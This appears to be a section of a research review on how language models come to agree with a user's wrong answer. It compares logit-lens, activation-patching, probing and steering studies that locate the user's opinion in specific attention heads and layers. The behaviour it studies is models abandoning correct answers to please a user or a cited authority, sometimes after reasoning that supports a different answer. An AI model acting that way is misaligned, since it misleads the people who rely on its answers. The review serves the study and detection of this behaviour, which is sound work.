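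In Jayabahu's game, a direction that detected truth well could still have little effect on the model's answers. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed Gemma-2-9B, on rival trials where the true bit was 1, pushing along the mixed direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.365 and 0.524. The ally-fitted direction was a much worse detector of truth, but pushing along it moved the share between 0.161 and 0.929. Since every trial received the same push, even this larger effect may reflect a general bias towards one answer.

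Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad controlled for this kind of bias by comparing a direction's effect on the correct word with its effect on a random word of the same length. On their scale, the direction from simple averages had an effect of 0.155, and the "true" direction from their own method had an effect of 0.439. A third method reached 0.411, although its probe classified claims less well and generalised poorly. A direction can therefore influence the output without reliably indicating whether a claim is true.

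A probe that recovers the right verdict on a flip is useful for verification whether or not the model used that information in its reply. However, the probe must also work, without retraining, on claims and opinions that were absent from its training data. Evidence that the model uses the information can make this more plausible, because a feature that the model relies on in many contexts is less likely to be an accident of one dataset, but only a test on new framings can confirm it.

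## Layer-by-layer readings of when the answer turns to the user's side

The best layer to probe depends on what happens inside the model when its answer flips to the user's. If the correct answer scores higher in the middle layers and the user's answer overtakes it later, a probe that reads the activations before the switch could recover the right verdict. If the user's opinion keeps the correct answer from ever scoring higher, the activations may still encode the truth, but finding it would take a trained probe. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two cases by applying the logit lens at every layer and recording which answer scores higher.

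*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) is a well-known precedent for the first case. Models classified short texts after seeing up to 40 worked examples, whose labels were either all correct or all wrong. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of example until about layer 13 and then diverged sharply. With wrong labels, the complete model averaged 37.4% over 14 datasets. Disabling every layer after the sixteenth raised this to 47.7%, which shows that the later layers were making the answers worse. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the damage to attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that copied wrong labels from the examples. In a larger model, GPT-NeoX, disabling the late layers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

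### A wrong opinion before the question

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took layer-by-layer readings of models that had been given a user's opinion. They first measured how seven open models of about 7 billion parameters answered MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. To add a user's opinion, they began the prompt with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option chosen at random. The models replied with a single letter. On average they chose the user's option 63.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

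These figures include questions that the model would get wrong anyway, so they are not flip rates. In the study's tables for users who claim some level of expertise, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer in at least 80% of the cases where they rejected the user's option, but Falcon, OPT and Pythia did so in only 29 to 34%. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time, so those three models probably knew too little for an opinion to override anything. Wang and colleagues used Llama and Qwen, the two strongest of the seven models, for the layer-by-layer analysis.

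Wang and colleagues also rewrote the opinion in the third person, so that the prompt reported what a professor or a novice believes instead of what the user believes. Every model agreed with the opinion less often. They report an average difference of 13.6 percentage points, although the rates in their tables give about 16.

### The Decision Score

To follow the answer through the layers, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the position where the model gives its answer and took the scores, or logits, of the four letters. They then put the logits on a common scale, which they call the Decision Score:

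DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

Here l_x is the logit of option x, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the correct answer is D, the user believes B, and the logits at some layer are 2 for A, 5 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D. The correct answer scores (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75 and the user's option scores (5 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 1, so the user's option is ahead at this layer.

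Decision Scores don't show how large the lead is. If all four logits were a hundred times smaller, the scores would stay the same, but the probabilities, computed over the four letters alone, would change from 70% for B and 26% for D to about 25% each. Some option also scores 1 at every layer, even where the letters differ only by noise. The scores are therefore meaningful only as averages over many questions, and an average doesn't show how many of the answers have turned to the user's side.

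In Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores of the correct answer and the user's option hardly differ in the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion. They separate around layers 16 to 19. Without the opinion, the correct answer scores higher, but with it the user's option does, and is well ahead by about layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift to the user's option happens at about layer 22.

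Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, but in their curves the correct answer never builds a strong lead when the prompt includes the opinion. They acknowledge this when they write that the opinion prevents a preference that would otherwise develop. With GPT-J and wrong labels, by contrast, stopping at an earlier layer gave better answers. Individual questions could still switch from the correct answer to the user's partway through, as GPT-J did with wrong labels, because averaging over questions that switch at different layers would blur the switches.

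*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports layer-by-layer readings of three models of different sizes. The readings showed a mid-layer peak with an excess of 127% in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and no excess in Llama-3.1-70B. A signal that rises in the middle layers and then falls may therefore be mainly a feature of small models, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Pandey's argument that models register the user's error before agreeing rests mostly on interventions.

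### How late is late?

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a turn between layers 16 and 19 comes just past the middle. Layer 22 in Qwen2.5-7B is nearer the end, since that model has 28. "Late" here refers only to when the logit lens first shows an answer. Activations at earlier layers may contain information that affects the final answer, but in directions the output layer doesn't respond to.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses the term "answer retrieval" only for the step that writes an answer into the last token's residual stream in a form the output layer can use. It finds a similar sharp separation after layer 16, but also reports that the opinion reaches the last token earlier, in a form the logit lens misses. The flat curves in the early layers therefore show only that no answer is ready for output. The model may already have taken in the opinion or worked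 out the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues argue that the turn has a second, deeper stage. Their evidence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence compares P and Q, the next-token probabilities that the logit lens gives at the same layer for the neutral and the framed prompt. In Llama, it is negligible through the middle layers and rises sharply only after the Decision Scores have separated. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's preference shifts first and that a deeper change in its representations then consolidates the shift.

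A simpler explanation is that the four letters receive little of the total probability until the last layers. Suppose the neutral prompt gives 70% of the four letters' combined probability to the correct letter and 10% to the user's letter, and the framed prompt swaps these two values but changes nothing else. The divergence is then 1.17 times the four letters' share of the total probability, which is about 0.01 if that share is 1% and about 1.16 if it is 99%. The preference for the user's option is equally strong in both cases, so the divergence can rise long after the preference has changed, without any second stage.

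To test for causation, Wang and colleagues patched activations between the two prompts at what they call the critical layer, where the KL divergence peaks. They report Llama's peak at around layer 23, but they patched at layer 32, the last layer. Putting the neutral activation into the framed run lowered agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%.

Only a normalisation step and the output layer come after layer 32, and they compute the answer from the last token's vector. Swapping that vector therefore swaps the answer, whether the opinion took effect at layer 5 or layer 31. When users claimed some expertise, Llama agreed with them 46 to 49% of the time, so 47% is about what one would expect if the patch simply carried over the framed run's answers. Finding where the shift begins requires patches at many layers and tokens, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment with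 Chicago and Toronto.

### Does the speaker's authority matter?

Wang and colleagues also had users describe themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts, and concluded that expertise hardly matters. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They took questions from US medical licensing exams and added a hint after the answer options, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." For each question, they attributed the same wrong answer in turn to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a physician.

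On questions the models answered correctly without a hint, accuracy under the physician's hint was 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. Joswin and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of about 60%, but the baseline is 100% because the questions were selected for having been answered correctly. Hints flipped fewer answers with each step down in rank. In Gemma, the chief resident's hint flipped 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68.

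The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Medical licensing questions |
| Place of the opinion | Before the question | After the answer options |
| Speaker | The user, or a third person in a separate test | A third person |
| Levels of authority | Descriptions of skill, written by GPT-4o | Recognised stages of a medical career |
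| Questions counted | All | Those answered correctly without a hint |

Joswin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the levels of authority. A physician's title conveys institutional standing, unlike the description "able to work independently on common tasks". They also say that Wang and colleagues randomly paired expertise with unrelated subjects, though the published description could equally mean that each prompt used the question's own subject. Finally, they suggest that models may discount what users claim about themselves.

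Wang and colleagues' tables support this last explanation. In the first person, Llama agreed with 48.7% of beginners and 45.8% of advanced experts, so expertise if anything lowered agreement. In the third person, all four models that did clearly better than guessing agreed with experts more often than with beginners. Llama's agreement rose from 23.9% with beginners to 35.3% with experts, Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 23.5% to 34.1%, and Mistral's and OLMoE's rose by about 6 and 9 points. The finding that expertise hardly matters therefore holds only when users describe themselves. Even then, Pythia's rates varied by 7 points, more than the paper's stated maximum of 4.4.

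*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a user's tentative suggestion ("I think the answer might be …") with one from a Stanford professor. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the user's wrong answer on 38.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and to the professor's on 83.9%. Gemma-2-9B switched on 21.9% and 50.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B on about half in both cases. The two prompts differ in both speaker and rank, so the comparison can't separate these effects. It does show that a third-person opinion can sway a model more than a first-person one. A verifier tested only with "I believe" could therefore fail more often on claims that cite an authority.

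### Whether the correct answer is erased

Joswin and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where the answer turns to the user's side. They define the peak layer as the first layer from which, under the physician's hint, the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. This is layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen3. Before the peak layer, the curves for all four ranks stay close to the no-hint curve. After it, the hinted letter overtakes the correct one only under the physician's hint.

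They take this as evidence that the rank of the person giving the hint affects how strongly it overrides the model's answer, but not at which layer. However, the curves for the lower ranks are averages over questions whose answers flipped when a physician gave the hint. Most of those answers don't flip when a student gives it, so the average would show no crossover even if the few that did flip had switched completely to the hinted answer.

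Joswin and colleagues mainly claim that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's activations. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to read the correct letter on prompts without hints, then applied them unchanged to prompts with hints. On questions where the physician's hint flipped Gemma's answer, probe accuracy fell from above 0.9 at the peak layer to about 0.05 in later layers, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The probes kept working on questions where the model resisted the hint.

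In both groups, the frozen probes mostly followed the model's answer. They would also do this if they had learned to predict the coming answer instead of the truth, as Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes did. Joswin and colleagues argue that because both linear and nonlinear probes failed, the information was not merely rearranged. But both probes learned from the same examples, so the nonlinear one could also have learned to predict the answer instead of the truth. Testing whether the information was erased requires refitting a probe on cases where the model's answer flipped.

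Because the hint comes after the question and the options, it can't change the activations at those tokens or erase any information they contain about the correct answer. Any loss has to occur at later tokens, including the last one, where the answer forms. Wang and colleagues put the opinion first, which is a harder test for a probe.

Another experiment by Joswin and colleagues gives better evidence about timing than the patch at Llama's last layer. For each question that the physician's hint had flipped, they took the last token's activation at the peak layer with the hint, subtracted the one without it, and added the difference to the run without a hint. This amounts to activation patching, because

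h_baseline + (h_physician − h_baseline) = h_physician

The patch changed 63 to 82% of answers to the hinted letter, so the last token usually carries enough information by the peak layer to produce the flip. When the researchers instead added the difference averaged over all questions, at most 7% of answers flipped, about the same as with a random vector. They conclude that the model has no general direction for trusting an authority. But if the hinted letter varies from question to question, averaging cancels the part of the difference that identifies the letter. The average could still contain a general signal to defer that doesn't specify a letter.

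### Late in the written reasoning

In these experiments the model answers immediately with a single letter. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it can turn to the user's side at any point in that text. Joswin and colleagues describe a question about a diabetic patient on which Gemma correctly reasoned, with and without the physician's hint, that the urine would be low in bicarbonate. With the hint, it then chose an option that lists raised bicarbonate. The correct physiology was still available to the model when it gave the wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with complete erasure. In another example, Qwen3-8B changed the medical facts themselves, attributing a caramel smell to the wrong disease. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either pattern is.

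Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tried to find the sentence at which a model turns. The study uses four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and school science questions that each model usually answers correctly on a neutral prompt. In a conversation of several turns, the user talks about the topic, often with some personal stake in it, and then suggests a wrong answer. To measure a sentence's effect, Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

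importance = (accuracy when continuing from before the sentence) − (accuracy when continuing from after it)

A sycophantic anchor is a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5. In one example, the question is what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and the user, whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami, suggests tidal waves. The model at first gives a higher probability to the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence it mentions the tsunami and leans towards the user's answer, and the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer falls from +5.4 to −2.4. The switch from the correct answer to the user's happens over the course of the text, not from layer to layer.

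Anchors were most common 5 to 15% of the way into the reasoning. The model may turn towards the user and back several times before it answers, although Duszenko describes anchors as sentences that commit it to agreement. In 509 traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, there were 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or about ten for each trace that contained a strong anchor. The importances of all the sentences in a trace add up to the total fall in accuracy, which can't exceed 1, so ten falls of at least 0.5 are possible only if accuracy recovers between them.

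Duszenko also trained probes to detect anchors. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 55 to 68% at the last token of the prompt and 73 to 78% at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The increase in accuracy supports the first claim better than the second. In the smallest model, the probe already reached 68% before any reasoning and was only 8.5 points more accurate at the anchor. The models also sampled their text with some randomness, so even a perfect reading of the prompt could not predict every outcome.

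It is also unclear how much these probes add to reading the text. Duszenko compared them with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. The probe did better on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by 91.9% to 76.7%, and about the same on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Falcon-H1R-7B, the word-frequency classifier did better, by 75.9% to 67.2%. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which has a hybrid architecture, stores the signal in components that the probes didn't read. But the evidence for this is inconsistent. In the discussion, Duszenko describes probes at Falcon's layer 34 as performing exactly at chance, while the main results give 79.3% for the same layer on a related task.

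Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found more information about the model's eventual answer in the activations at the end of the prompt. They gave three open models questions with a hint towards one option, for example from an expert, and trained nonlinear probes on the activations just before the reasoning began. The probes predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.82. Some of these switches were from one wrong answer to another, so not all of them are flips.

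Mirtaheri and Belkin also traced the hint through the reasoning. On exam questions with an expert's suggestion, a probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B identified the hinted option with an accuracy of 0.99 at the start. Accuracy fell towards chance in the middle of the reasoning and returned to 0.95 at the end, even though the researchers had excluded reasoning that mentioned the hint. The model could still have had access to the hint during the dip, because the activations at the hint's tokens remain available to later tokens. Probes at the end of the reasoning could often identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so a readable hint doesn't mean that the model will follow it.

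### A lens fitted to each layer

Feng and colleagues studied layers and written reasoning together. Because the logit lens can misread intermediate layers, they used the tuned lens, which first transforms each layer's activations with a weight matrix and an offset. These are fitted for each layer so that the lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. This helps the tuned lens detect an upcoming answer earlier than the logit lens can, but it also means that the lens estimates the model's final output. If the activations contain a correct answer that doesn't affect the output, the fitting does nothing to make the lens show it.

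The model's leaning is measured as the logit of the answer it gave on the neutral prompt minus the logit of the answer suggested by the user or the professor. On neutral prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, this difference is close to zero through the early and middle layers and then rises steeply. When the prompt contains a suggestion, the final layer already leans towards the suggested answer before the model has written anything. An instruction to reason step by step weakens this leaning, even before the reasoning starts.

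Feng and colleagues then divided the reasoning into ten equal parts and repeated the reading at each one. They sorted the examples by whether the model followed the suggestion when it answered directly and when it reasoned first. When the model followed the suggestion both times, its leaning towards the suggested answer grew stronger. When it followed the suggestion only in its direct answer, an early leaning towards the suggestion reversed during the reasoning. When it followed the suggestion only after reasoning, it shifted towards the suggested answer. The researchers conclude from these shifts that the input does not determine the outcome in advance.

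Part of this pattern follows from how the examples were sorted, since the leaning at the end of the reasoning should match the answer that defined the group. The starting points are more informative because some examples began leaning toward the suggestion and ended leaning against it, so a reading taken before the reasoning would have predicted the wrong verdict. Together with Mirtaheri and Belkin's results, this suggests that the prompt gives the model a tendency that the reasoning can strengthen or reverse. If a verifier uses a model that reasons before it answers, its designers therefore have to decide whether to read the activations before, during or at the end of the reasoning.

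On questions that models had first answered correctly, reasoning reduced switches to the user's wrong answer in five of the six models that Feng and colleagues tested. The rate fell from 38.3 to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, but rose from 8.1 to 17.2% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When models reasoned about questions with a correct answer and still chose the suggested one, the most common fault was inconsistency. The reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the model then abruptly concluded with the suggestion. A second model could catch some of these cases without access to activations by comparing each verdict with the reasoning that precedes it.

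## Interventions that locate the user's opinion inside the model

The logit lens misses the user's opinion when it first reaches the last token, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, by Chen, Ying and colleagues, used activation patching at every layer to find when the opinion begins to affect the answer. The paper studied answer flips on four-option science and medicine questions in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

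### Three runs of one question

Each question comes in three versions. In the paper's example, the correct answer is (D), helium. The plain run uses a neutral prompt, and the model picks D. In the deceptive run, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model picks B. The label-swapped run contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the two options, leaving their texts in place, so helium is now B and the model correctly picks B. All three prompts end with the opening words of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is a letter.

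Chen and colleagues copied the last token's activation at one layer of the plain run into the same place in one of the other two runs. They then measured how far the answer moved back from B to D. Let a_plain be the letter that the model chooses in the plain run and a_target the letter that it chooses in the run receiving the patch. Then

Δ = logit(a_plain) − logit(a_target)

normalized logit difference at layer l = (Δ_patched(l) − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

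Suppose D leads B by 6 in the plain run and trails it by 2 in the deceptive run. If a patch puts D ahead by 2, the measure is (2 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored D's lead from the plain run.

A patch into the deceptive run can restore D by removing the opinion's influence or by carrying over a finished answer, as a patch at the last layer does. The label-swapped run helps tell these apart because it has no opinion to remove, so a patch can restore D there only once the plain run's last token holds the letter D. If a patch restores D in the deceptive run at an earlier layer than in the label-swapped run, it has probably removed the opinion's influence.

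In Llama, patches into the label-swapped run had almost no effect through layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, the same boundary that the logit lens shows. Patches into the deceptive run began to work at about layer 12. Chen and colleagues call the earlier step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval. Retrieval began at layer 18 in Mistral and layer 28 in Gemma. The retrieval layers for Llama and Gemma match those at which Joswin and colleagues saw a physician's hint overtake the correct answer.

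The label swap leaves open one possibility, that before layer 17 the plain run's last token already represents "helium" without the letter. Patching that representation into the deceptive run would help restore D, but in the label-swapped run it would support B, which is helium's letter there. If so, the early effect could come partly from the correct answer. Experiments on individual attention heads make this less likely.

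### The heads that carry the opinion

An attention head at the last token assigns a weight to each token up to that point, takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens, and adds it to the last token's residual stream. Chen and colleagues patched the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads one at a time and found two groups. Heads from layer 17 onward had similar effects in the deceptive and label-swapped runs (a correlation of 0.85), as expected if they retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. A few heads before layer 17, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had strong effects only in the deceptive run.

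Probes on the heads' outputs support this division. In the deceptive run, the opinion heads' outputs strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one. In the plain run, they strongly encoded neither, so patching in their plain-run outputs should not carry over the correct answer. The retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run. An answer probe trained on the retrieval heads with neutral prompts would therefore probably switch to the user's answer in the deceptive run.

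The researchers then patched several opinion heads at once. In a separate test, they zeroed single heads, which removes everything the head contributes. Every deceptive run was already a flip, so agreement with the user started at 100% and accuracy at 0%.

| Model | Agreement after patching the strongest heads | Correct answers on flips after zeroing one head, at best | Loss of accuracy on neutral prompts, at most |
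|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44% | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0% | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8% | 5.3 points |

The opinion is concentrated in fewer heads in Llama than in the other two models. Every opinion in the deceptive runs was wrong, so the results don't show what the model would lose if these heads were zeroed when the user is right.

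The opinion heads seem to pass on a reference to the user's answer, not the answer itself. Chen and colleagues patched a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. A retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more probable in the second prompt. An opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, presumably because a reference such as "the option the user named" points to something else in a new prompt. This would also explain why the logit lens doesn't detect the opinion when it arrives.

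The heads already exist before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the version of Llama without that training. But the assistant model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the untuned model. The strongest retrieval heads had nearly the same effect in both models (0.118 and 0.117). Assistant training seems to have made the model more responsive to a stated answer without changing how it retrieves one.

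### Other ways of stating an opinion, and plain doubt

A head that only copied an answer letter would matter little outside multiple-choice tests, so Chen and colleagues repeated the head patching with three other prompt formats. In the first, the model answered trivia questions in free form, with no letters to copy. In the second, the model answered correctly and the user then proposed a different option. In the third, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". In each format, eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as in the original test.

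The overlap fell to four of ten when the user expressed doubt without naming an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). Some heads that had worked against agreement when the user named an option now contributed to the flip. Several of them strongly encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. But the conversation already contains the model's first answer by this point, and the heads may have copied the letter from there. A probe that finds the correct answer after this pushback may therefore be detecting the earlier answer in the transcript. The evidence on doubt also covers fewer models, because Gemma-2-9B flipped on only 0.8% of the questions, too few to analyse.

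In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues studied this kind of doubt in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the user then questioned each answer. Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%. The researchers trained probes on activations from the residual stream, individual attention heads and MLPs to distinguish sycophantic replies from others. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.

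Probes on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and probes on its MLPs reached 97.3%. The wording of the replies may account for some of this accuracy. The sycophantic reply in the paper's example opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", which a probe could detect without capturing anything about the facts.

Genadi and colleagues tested whether the directions also control behaviour by adding a multiple of each one to the activations while the model was answering, a technique called steering. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the model then gave up.

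| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

Only steering the attention heads clearly improved results in both models, although probes on Gemma's residual stream had classified almost perfectly. Steering Llama's heads in a random direction also lowered the rate by 9 points, so part of the drop came from disturbing the heads at all. On MMLU exam questions, which were not used to train the probes, steering lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, and the instruction to stay truthful lowered it about as much, to 58.3%.

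In one example, Gemma correctly answered that *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, then reversed its answer. With steering, it still apologised but kept the correct answer. A probe that detects deferential language can therefore wrongly flag a correct verdict.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a truth direction from earlier work. Steering along the truth direction made both the first and second answers more accurate but left the rate of reversals unchanged. The cosine similarity between the two directions in each head averaged −0.22, where −1 would mean exact opposites. This suggests that probes for sycophancy and truth measure largely different things in these models.

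### Persuasion that redirects attention

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, examined the later step, in which the model selects an option. In their prompts, the user says "let me make the case for the answer I believe" and argues for a wrong answer, appealing to logic, credibility or emotion, before listing the four options. In the neutral version, the user states no preference. Although the system prompt instructed the models to put factual accuracy above agreement, between 34% and 63% of the arguments changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

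When the output of each component was replaced with its value from the neutral run, a few heads mattered far more than the rest. In Llama-3-8B, restoring head 24 in layer 17 raised the correct option's probability by 47.3 percentage points on average, while restoring the next most effective head raised it by 12.0. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads. The outputs of these heads fall into four clusters, one for each option, and a successful argument moves the output from the correct option's cluster to the cluster for the option the user favours.

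A decision head could produce the wrong output because it looks at the wrong option or because the argument has altered what it finds there. Its output is, up to a fixed transformation,

output = Σ α_j v_j

where α_j is the attention weight on token j and v_j is the vector computed from that token. Sun and colleagues restored only the weights from the neutral run and kept the vectors from the persuasive one. If the argument had mainly corrupted the vectors, this would have helped little.

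| Decision head | Gain from restoring the whole output | Gain from restoring attention only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, layer 17 | 47.3 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma-3 12B, layer 29 | 65.7 points | 56.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, layer 18 | 36.4 points | 27.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, first head | 28.4 points | 19.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, second head | 36.1 points | 28.2 points |

Attention alone accounts for 70 to 89% of the gain. These percentages are averages over only clear-cut flips, in which the chosen option led by at least 0.10 in probability both before and after the argument. The attention heads mostly copy the identity of whichever option they attend to, so an argument can change the answer by redirecting their attention.

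The attention depends largely on a single direction in the activations at the option tokens, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature. The option with the highest value along this direction receives the most attention. When they raised one option's value by eight standard deviations, Llama chose that option 55.7% of the time and OLMo 87.7%, compared with the 25% expected if the change had no effect. Raising the value along a random direction had almost no effect. Eight standard deviations is a very large change, so the test shows that the feature can control the choice, but it doesn't show how much the feature varies in ordinary prompts.

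Earlier heads set the feature by carrying information from the argument to the option tokens. To find these heads, the researchers replaced the name of the favoured answer in the argument with a phrase such as "a person" but left the name in the list of options. They then copied the outputs of eight earlier heads at the option tokens from this version into the persuasive run. This raised the correct answer's probability in Llama by 37.8 points, 46% of the difference between the two versions. The researchers used only replacements that led the model to answer correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how often removing the name prevents a flip.

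### Where the findings agree and conflict

Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found that Llama's answer takes shape in attention heads from layer 17 and that the opinion acts through earlier heads. They disagree about where those earlier heads write. In Chen's study, a few heads writing to the last token carry most of the opinion's effect. In Sun's, the argument acts largely by changing the option tokens, which the last token then attends to.

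The prompts may explain the difference. A user who names one letter gives the model something to refer to, whereas several sentences of argument can affect how it processes later options. Both effects may also occur in the same prompt. When Sun and colleagues restored single heads in Llama's layers 14 and 15, the correct answer gained 6 to 9 points per head, which is consistent with some of the opinion reaching the last token before layer 17.

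Noël (2026), in *Belief Without Justification*, points to a different component. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, sycophancy depended on a single MLP weight matrix. Any matrix W can be written as a sum,

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term responds to one input direction v and writes along one output direction u, with strength s. The terms run from strongest to weakest. Weakening the dominant part of that matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it made the models more sycophantic by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. In a companion paper, Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that strong compression also affected other capabilities, although one small Gemma model became both less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

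This is hard to reconcile with the work on attention. Sun and colleagues found that restoring whole MLP layers did much less than restoring the decision heads, and Genadi and colleagues found that steering MLPs barely helped. But editing a weight matrix changes the computation at every token of every prompt, whereas patching restores one component's output in one prompt. An MLP also can't move the user's opinion to the last token, because it processes each token separately. The findings could both hold if attention heads move the opinion and an MLP affects how strongly the model acts on it. Testing this would require editing the matrix and then repeating the head patching in the same model.

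Noël reports one exception, Mistral-7B, where sycophancy was spread out and the edit failed. Chen and colleagues likewise found the opinion in more heads in Mistral than in Llama, but the same was true of Gemma-2-9B, so the match may be a coincidence.

Two sets of attention heads related to sycophancy can have opposite roles. Zeroing opinion heads reduces agreement with the user, whereas silencing the heads that Pandey identified in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement from 28% to 81%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads reflect truthfulness, because Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones.

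### Which token still holds the answer

In Llama, the correct answer may never reach the last token before the user's opinion does, so moving an answer probe at that token to an earlier layer might not help. Before about layer 12, the token seems to hold neither the opinion nor an answer. From layer 12 to 16 it holds the opinion but no answer letter, and from layer 17 it holds the letter of the user's answer. This is an inference from patching, which detects only information that affects the output. A probe might still find a trace of the correct answer that the model doesn't use, or a representation of the answer's text that forms before the letter.

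The information may instead persist at the option tokens. Zeroing an opinion head adds no information about the right answer, yet it let Llama answer up to 44% of the flipped questions correctly. The model must have recovered those answers from the rest of the framed prompt's activations, most likely those at the option tokens. Chen and colleagues did not test this directly because they patched only the last token. The attention patch by Sun and colleagues is weaker evidence because the restored weights come from a run in which the model had already found the correct option, so the patch itself directs the head's attention to that option.

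A user's opinion can mislead a probe at the option tokens only if the opinion comes before the options, as the persuasive arguments did. On neutral prompts that the model answers correctly, the option-routing feature usually marks the correct option. A probe trained on those prompts could learn to read that feature, and would then pick the wrong option when an argument shifts the feature to it. Truth can therefore be aliased with the model's upcoming answer at the option tokens too.

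Sun and colleagues trained probes at the option tokens of persuasive prompts to distinguish the correct option from the one the user argued for. The probes were 81 to 90% accurate on new questions, compared with 50% for guessing. But the user always argued for the wrong option, so a probe could have matched every label just by detecting which option the argument supported.

The same ambiguity affects their attempt to correct the models. They trained a small adjustment to the decision heads' attention, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points on new questions and changed about 4 to 5% of the answers to neutral prompts. It also worked on types of argument left out of training. The adjustment may have worked by helping the heads select the correct option, or by reducing their attention to whichever option the user defended. Testing it on arguments for correct answers would distinguish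 the two explanations.

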